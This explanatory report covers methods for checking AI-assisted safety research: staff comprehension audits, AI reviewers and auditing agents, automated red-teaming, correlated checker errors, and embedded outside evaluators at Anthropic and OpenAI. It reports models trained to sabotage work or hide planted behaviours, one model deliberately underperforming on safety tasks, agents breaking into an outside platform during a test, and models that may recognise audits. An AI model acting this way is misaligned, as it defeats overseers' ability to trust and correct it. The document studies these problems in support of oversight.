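Suppose that a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A contribution picked at random then passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For this chance to be at least *p*, the company needs ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*) audits, rounded up. With *f* at 25% and *p* at 99%, the formula gives just over 16, so the company needs 17 audits. The first three rows below are from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last follows from the same formula.

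| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The total number of contributions does not appear in the formula. If AI raises a company's output tenfold and a quarter of the work would still fail, 17 audits remain enough. This is the proposal's best answer to the problem of volume, but it works only because the audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, not to find every contribution that nobody understands. If a company produces 1,000 contributions in three months and 50 of them would fail, 90 random audits will find four or five and miss about 45. If output rises tenfold and the failure rate stays the same, 90 audits will miss more than 490.

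A run of passes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if 16% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 chosen at random would all pass about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, 17 passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 16%, and 90 passes rule out rates above roughly 3%.

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure and pick contributions independently. If they recognise only half the failures, a company needs 35 audits instead of 17. If they take several contributions from the same team, whose members probably share habits, the additional audits reveal less. Audits prompted by warning signs may find problems sooner, but they can't show how common the problems are across the company, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to report those audits separately.

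Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150. At that rate, 90 audits in a quarter would keep about eight auditors busy full time. The company could easily afford them, but they would need as much expertise as the people they examine, and few independent organisations have such staff.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do, so an examination of understanding must be either impossible or a formality. Bodkin and colleagues reply that auditors would not expect anyone to explain more about a model's behaviour than the field can. This is a good reply for code and experiments, which people can understand. But it means that a team can pass without knowing whether its new recipe changed the model in ways that no test covered, which the people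 who approve releases would want to know. Nuclear reactor operators also have to pass examinations, but the principles behind a reactor are much better understood than those behind a large model.

Staff could also cram for the meeting. The auditors try to prevent this by giving short notice and asking follow-up questions and questions the team has not seen. A team that crams does end up understanding the audited contributions, but these are a sample of all its contributions. The audit could then overstate how well the team understands the rest, which nobody will have crammed for.

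Some evidence suggests that questions of this kind can detect familiarity with a piece of work. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 researchers on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar one, with eight questions and 15 minutes per paper. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Researchers did not do detectably better on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on those from other fields, so general expertise may not be enough to pass, though the sample was small.

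That was a fairly easy test, however. Auditors have to distinguish an engineer who followed the work closely from one who skimmed the agents' summaries, and even the second engineer knows much more about a change than a stranger would. Payan and colleagues' study also used AI to write the questions and score the answers, whereas Bodkin and colleagues want human auditors to do both.

Another worry is that individual engineers would be blamed for systems they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues make the whole team responsible for understanding its work, and they rule out disciplining people who fail to understand it or giving them bad performance reviews. Lin and colleagues add that if a job makes understanding impossible, responsibility should move to the people who designed the job. These rules would help, but everyone in a team of four will still know whose answer delayed the release.

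Finally, competitors may skip the audits and release their models sooner, which would put pressure on a careful company to weaken its own audits. To resist that pressure, Bodkin and colleagues count on independent auditors, public reporting and the company's own interest in knowing what it is building. They concede that the strongest protection would be a legal requirement for every leading developer. This is the weakest of the replies, because it depends on rules that do not yet exist. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but neither promise includes tests of whether staff understand their work.

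No AI laboratory has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial in which a failure would not block any release. Two auditors would grade each team separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. The trial would show what the audits cost and whether the grades are consistent. But if the auditors found hardly any gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. One remedy, suggested by Payan and colleagues' design, is to have some staff try to defend a contribution they had no part in and see whether the auditors fail them.

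### Would people who understand a change notice its errors?

People who understand a change may still miss its errors. Payan and colleagues write that understanding a piece of research is necessary for checking it, but does not show that anyone has checked it or that it is correct.

Under Bodkin and colleagues' rules, a team can pass an audit even if its analysis is faulty. In one of their fictional cases, an engineer sees a six-point swing in a benchmark result, reruns the test with a different random seed and reports only the second result. When an auditor asks why the first run doesn't count, the engineer has no good answer. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer knew what had happened and could reason about it. Bodkin and colleagues count this as an error of scientific judgement, not a lack of understanding. They separate the two so that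 the grade measures only understanding and staff have less reason to hide mistakes.

The same rule could let the flawed training recipe through. If the team lead had known that the code removed only exact copies, but had wrongly judged that near-copies did not matter, the team could still have passed, perhaps with a recommendation to look into the near-copies. The company could then have trained its next model relying on the same flawed evidence.

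To find out whether people notice errors, a company has to give them work that contains known errors and count how many they find. The bug diagnosis that Lin and colleagues suggest comes close to this. Payan and colleagues also used "planted-error" questions, but these were multiple choice and showed the researchers what to look for. Mistakes are harder to spot when nobody has said there are any.

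Audits might still lead people to catch more errors, because they would give every team a reason to read its agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. They expect comprehension audits to have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this in AI research.

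## The case for letting AI check AI

Comprehension audits would cover only a few dozen pieces of work each quarter, and supporters of AI review are mainly concerned with the work left unexamined. A company can run as many copies of an AI reviewer as its computing power allows, and a model that is better at writing code is usually also better at reviewing it. No other kind of review can grow as fast as AI output. People would read what the AI flags and spend the rest of their time testing the AI reviewers, for instance by planting errors for them to find.

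In the backlog example, ten reviewers could check 100 of the 640 changes that arrived each day. Suppose 32 of the 640 contain a serious error. If the reviewers pick 100 changes at random, they will see about five of the bad ones. An AI reviewer that flags 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones would give them about 86 changes to read, 26 of them bad, and leave them some time to test the AI. Six or seven bad changes a day would still get through. But if the AI flagged 20% of the good changes, the reviewers would get about 147 changes a day, more than they could read. The plan therefore needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate.

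Some people support the plan without much enthusiasm. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options".

### AI review of code

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to review their own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI built its reviewer because AI agents soon write more code than people can check thoroughly. The reviewer reads every internal pull request, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive, according to a talk by Trębacz. It does much better when it can read the whole codebase rather than only the changed lines. The reactions show that developers find its comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs it misses.

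Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them if it had checked every change. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would have been an improvement.

However, the sample contains only bugs that broke a product badly enough for someone to notice. A bug that makes a safety test score too high breaks nothing, so it would not be included. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate with the figure, and a reviewer that objected to half of all changes would also catch many bugs. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the code, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting Claude's own mistakes.

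*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted both the bugs that AI reviewers fix and the damage they do. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Either the same model or the other one then reviewed each solution and submitted a final version, without being able to run the code. Hidden tests determined which programs worked.

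| Writer | Reviewer | Working before review | Working after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude was the better programmer on these problems, and review by GPT-5.5 made its work worse. Part of the reason is that only ten of Claude's programs were wrong and 106 were correct, so the reviewer had far more chances to break a program than to fix one. When it broke a correct program, it was in effect acting on a false alarm. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that AI reviewers systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. A company can limit the damage by having the reviewer flag problems without changing the code,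 and by running tests afterwards. But as the code gets better, a reviewer needs a lower false-alarm rate to be useful.

### How an agent investigates a model

An auditing agent is an AI system that searches another model, the target, for hidden or unwanted behaviour. It talks to the target, forms a guess about what might be wrong, tests the guess with further conversations and writes a report. It may also have tools that let it write the start of the target's answer or see part of the activity inside the target's network.

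One of the targets in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a model trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. Another tool let it make the target write the user's messages as well as its own. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the target treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

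Most of the results were worse than that. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, planted one of 14 behaviours in each, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The agent, running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the target model. With the best tool, which generated many varied passages for the target to continue, it found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs. On the hardest group of models, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

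A more capable agent would probably do better. But these flaws may have been unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces inside a model. The scoring was also generous, since the agent made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up all ten. Some tools also created false leads. One meant to make the target more honest often led it to report faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate dropped to 22.3%.

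In an experiment at Anthropic, four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later reported, in July 2025, that a single AI agent succeeded at the same task 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

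Anthropic tested two other agents at the same time. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each target and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the conversations to recognise them.

### What the person added in a blind test

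*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that came closer to a real approval decision. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations, starting from about 700 instructions. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

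Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, although the agent had correctly flagged nearly all the conversations in which the other two misbehaved. The agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed some minor misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

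One person caught three saboteurs in two hours by reading what the AI had flagged, which supports the proposed division of labour. The result also shows that people need access to the flagged conversations themselves, not only an AI's summary. However, the test was easy because the saboteurs did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. They also did not test models that can recognise an audit and behave well during it.

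### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming is easier to automate than an open-ended audit because the goal is defined in advance. One model writes many prompts meant to make the model being tested do something it should refuse. A program sends the prompts, and another model scores the answers. The system then varies the most successful prompts and tries again. It saves the attacks that worked so the company can repeat them on later models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and used its newest attacker models to search for more.

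Such a system can try far more attacks than a team of people, but it detects only the failures that its scoring model can detect. Training a model on the results can also hide a behaviour without removing it. To make their models harder to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues used automated red-teaming to find prompts that made the models reveal their planted behaviours, then trained them not to respond that way. The models revealed the behaviours much less often but still had them. A company that trains its model to resist every attack it finds could do the same by accident.

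### Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

Much safety research has neither the hidden tests of contest problems nor the known answers of planted flaws, and its reviewers may understand it less well than the AI that produced it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people judge more than they could alone.

In critique, a model points out possible flaws and a person checks them. In the earlier example of training for honesty, a critic model could have pointed to the line of code that removed only exact copies of test tasks, and the team lead would have needed to understand only that line. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges the point on which they disagree. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. In a third method, a weaker model that people trust supervises a stronger one.

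The evidence on weak supervisors is mixed, even apart from the trouble Anthropic's agents had reproducing their result in full-size models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that much of the benefit comes from what the weak supervisor knows and the strong model doesn't. Without such knowledge, a supervisor can do harm, as GPT-5.5 did when it reviewed Claude's programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with models that grade multiple-choice answers. A judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong, so it underrates models that are better than itself. It also overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

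Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that the existing methods are enough for safety research. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones better, and some of those will still be matters of opinion. For example, researchers may train a small model to misbehave and study how to detect the misbehaviour. Experts can disagree about how well the results apply to a much larger model whose faults are unintended. Debate works best when a conclusion follows step by step from its premises, but a judgement that a model is safe combines many uncertain findings, and no existing method handles the connections between them well.

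Another worry is that a model may be able to tell that an argument is wrong but not show a person where the error is. These worries reflect gaps in theory as much as failures in experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of test. In one, non-experts use AI to try to reach an answer that experts already know. In the other, one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to look for them.

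### Carlsmith's order of work

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that the order in which AI takes over this research can make up for some of these gaps. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, sorts it by how people can check the results:

- Some of it has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.
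- Some of it works like ordinary science, with experiments, predictions and results that others can repeat.
- The rest is conceptual, and people can check it only by thinking about it. A question of this kind is whether a method that works on today's models will still work on much more capable ones.

People have a good record of judging ordinary science, but they do worse in subjects such as philosophy and futurism, where they can't run a decisive experiment. Carlsmith therefore wants AI to start with research that can be checked by experiment or mathematics, and to do a huge amount of it. Much of that work should go into finding better ways to check research that can't be tested this way. The AI could test debate as a checking method on thousands of problems, or study whether models that behave well on tasks people can check also behave well on tasks they can't. It would only have to match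 the best human experts, and people could keep supervising it.

Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging how it came about. A manager may be good at finding an employee's honest mistakes but bad at finding bugs the employee has hidden on purpose. The manager's review is still useful if there is good reason to think the employee is honest. Similarly, AI-written research needs less scrutiny if a company has strong evidence that the model that wrote it has good motives.

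That evidence is not reassuring so far. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. frmsaul proposes a large public benchmark for such tasks, which could show what researchers can safely delegate and to which models. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public test of whether a model can be trusted to do safety research on its own.

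Even the research that seems easy to check may be harder to check than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent doing automated red-teaming has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. A good score doesn't show that it made these decisions well. Carlsmith accepts that the plan could fail because the AI works against it, because people can't judge the conceptual part or because companies don't allow enough time.

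### Can tests replace understanding the method?

*Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) raises a difficulty with relying on test results. It describes four levels of automation in the search for a way to build safe AI.

| Level | Who designs the safety method | What people rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People, with AI filling in details | Their own understanding of the method |
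| 2 | AI | Results of tests on the models it produces |
| 3 | AI | Those results, and their own check of the AI's reasoning |
| 4 | AI | The AI's judgement of when it is right |

Level 2 is attractive because people would only have to check whether the resulting models behaved well, without following the AI's ideas. But good test results are reassuring only if the tests would have exposed an unsafe model. To believe that, people need an argument about the whole arrangement, including the AI that does the research, what it is allowed to try and how the tests work. Once they have such an argument, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves and let AI fill in the details, which is level 1. That method needs as much scrutiny as any other that people design.

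Irving, Korbak and Hilton think automation could still be useful despite this. A level 1 plan could be much faster than human research, though they say people would still have to make the hardest part of the argument. Level 3 avoids the collapse, but people must then follow AI-written arguments that may be long and unfamiliar.

The same reasoning applies to testing AI reviewers with planted errors. A company whose auditing agents catch 95% of planted flaws would still need reason to think that real flaws resemble the planted ones. AuditBench gives reason to doubt this, because success rates varied greatly with the training method researchers used to plant the same 14 behaviours.

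### When two checkers miss the same error

The central objection to letting AI check AI is that the writer and the checker may share blind spots. So may two checkers. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches four fifths of what the first lets through, and together they miss only 4%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second adds less. With *m* as the miss rate of each and *r* as the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

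*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. With *m* at 20%:

| Correlation (*r*) | Errors that both miss | Chance that the second misses an error the first has missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers let through 120 of every 1,000 errors, three times the 40 a company would expect if it assumed the reviewers were independent.

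Measured correlations between models' errors are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. In the example, two reviewers whose misses were this correlated would both miss about 10% of errors.

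Adding more judges would not help much. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* judges with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was barely more accurate than its best member.

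The sentences were often ambiguous, and several of the models are now old, so the figure may not apply to finding bugs. But other studies found similar results. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

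Supporters reply that a company can choose checkers that fail in different ways. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had probably written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than two fifths undetected. This is the most direct evidence for the supporters' claim, but variety may not fully explain the difference. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so that model may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude.

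Different tools and evidence may help more than a model from a different developer. A reviewer that only reads code can miss an error that running the code would make obvious, and a formal proof can rule out some errors. In Anthropic's auditing puzzle, tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. But in AuditBench, tools for reading internals made the agent less successful on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

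A company can measure the correlation between two reviewers' misses instead of assuming it. For example, it might plant 200 errors and find that each reviewer misses 40. If the misses were independent, both reviewers would miss about eight of the same errors. If they both miss 24, the correlation is 0.5. The company then knows how much protection the second reviewer adds, at least against the kinds of errors it thought to plant.

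Bowkis and colleagues describe a kind of correlation that such a test would miss. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new model is not secretly working against its developers, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Even if the reviewers caught every other mistake, an error in that theory would undermine all ten conclusions, and the company would have far less evidence than it thought. A reviewer from another company would not help if it had learned the same theory.

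## The case for outside examiners inside the companies

People who work for the same company can miss the same problems, as two AI reviewers can. Employees use the same tests, learn the same theories of how models behave, and depend on an employer that earns money by releasing models. Supporters of outside examiners want people with no stake in a release to check the company's whole argument that its models are safe. They want these examiners to work inside the company, starting long before a model is finished.

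Apollo Research, which tests AI models for attempts to work secretly against their developers, makes this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have used the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have interfered with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to warning signs. Testers also have to account for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how it behaves.

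In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Testing a model can check only a small part of a safety argument. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, relies on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which an outsider with access to a model can at least try to disprove. Another is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave inside the company. An outsider can check that only with access to the monitoring system, its records and the people who run it.

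Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse and revised its earlier risk rating for the worse. An examiner who routinely checked the safeguards in use might have found the gap sooner.

### What a short test can show

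In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR could not establish a limit, and would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

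METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1, which came out in September. Anthropic provided several models' scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It did the work without pay and drafted the summary for the system card. Anthropic could then edit the text, though METR signed off on the final version.

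Ten business days is very little time to test whether a model can do weeks of research. Testers can run many copies of a task at once, but if a task takes five days and they discover at the end that they set it up badly, they have time for only one more attempt.

If outsiders have to base their conclusions on a company's internal data, it is better for them to see the data themselves than to read answers to a questionnaire. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The pilot showed that competing companies would accept a common assessment, though it covered only one month.

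### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded assessors, outside evaluators with employee-like access to their staff, data and systems. He wanted them partly to verify a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

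The METR team has six members. According to Dmytro Syzov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic gives them laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams use, and encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The report compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks.

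METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

This is a real change from earlier in the year, when Anthropic could veto METR's reviews altogether. But unlike a bank examiner, who works for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, METR has no legal powers over Anthropic. Its influence depends on what it can publish and on whether Anthropic's managers listen.

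### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes what each will do in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
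| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own tools for analysing a model's internals |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.)

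Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. An outsider who tested only the finished model could not do this.

However, the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

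In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage the people an examiner most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

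The publication rules matter as much as the access. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

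Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings. The public will therefore learn the least about internal models, where embedded assessment is most useful because outsiders have no released version to test.

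### Anthropic's argument about automated research

METR's reviews of one Anthropic argument show what outsiders can add. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR obtained the questions and found that the lowest estimate employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer and been right, the survey could not have shown that the chance was small.

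Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had initially given a different answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them before reporting the result. In its original review, METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But if a company asks only the more worried employees to reconsider, the result is likely to shift toward saying that the model is below the threshold.

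The wording may also have influenced employees. They were told in the survey that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but that did not rule out the danger. Progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

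METR agreed that the risk was very low, but considered Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own test results and on Opus 4.6 having been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating an important field. A company doesn't have evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model, and it never gets any for a model that it keeps to itself.

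METR's review ran from 6 March to 27 April. By the time it ended, Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### The August report and the threshold

The August report described the situation on 15 July, when Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Mowshowitz notes that on one measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

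Anthropic said publicly only that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR could read the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. With an estimate that close, there is almost an even chance that the true speedup is more than twofold. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but it didn't tell readers how close the company was to its own threshold.

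On 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So Anthropic and METR still differed about what the existing models had done. The timing doesn't show that METR's review prompted the announcement, because Anthropic had its own data and a policy that required it to act on expectations.

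Outsiders caught a badly designed survey, a miscounted answer and a gap in the argument, and they warned that a threshold might have been crossed unnoticed. The public could check most of the first review because METR described the questions and its objections in detail. Much less of the second could be checked, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold, though it did list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can check this.

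In that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories announced in October are narrower, but Anthropic might still have been able to redact this evidence under them, because some of it probably concerns how the company builds its models.

METR staff also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They reached this view even though the review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but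 made no redactions.

### How much assurance an examination gives

An announcement that outsiders have examined a company can mean anything from a questionnaire to months of work with full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At levels 2 and 3 they see more of the company and verify more for themselves. At level 4, auditors check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. Such an audit would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

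The levels measure how much people can rely on an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high level could show with little doubt that a model is dangerous.

METR's ten-day examination of Mythos 5.1 resembles level 1. Its embedded team should be able to do considerably better, because it can follow Anthropic's work over time and compare what managers write with what engineers tell it. But nothing in the published terms would let METR rule out deliberate deception, because it would need to know that Anthropic wasn't hiding any models, data or computing power from it.

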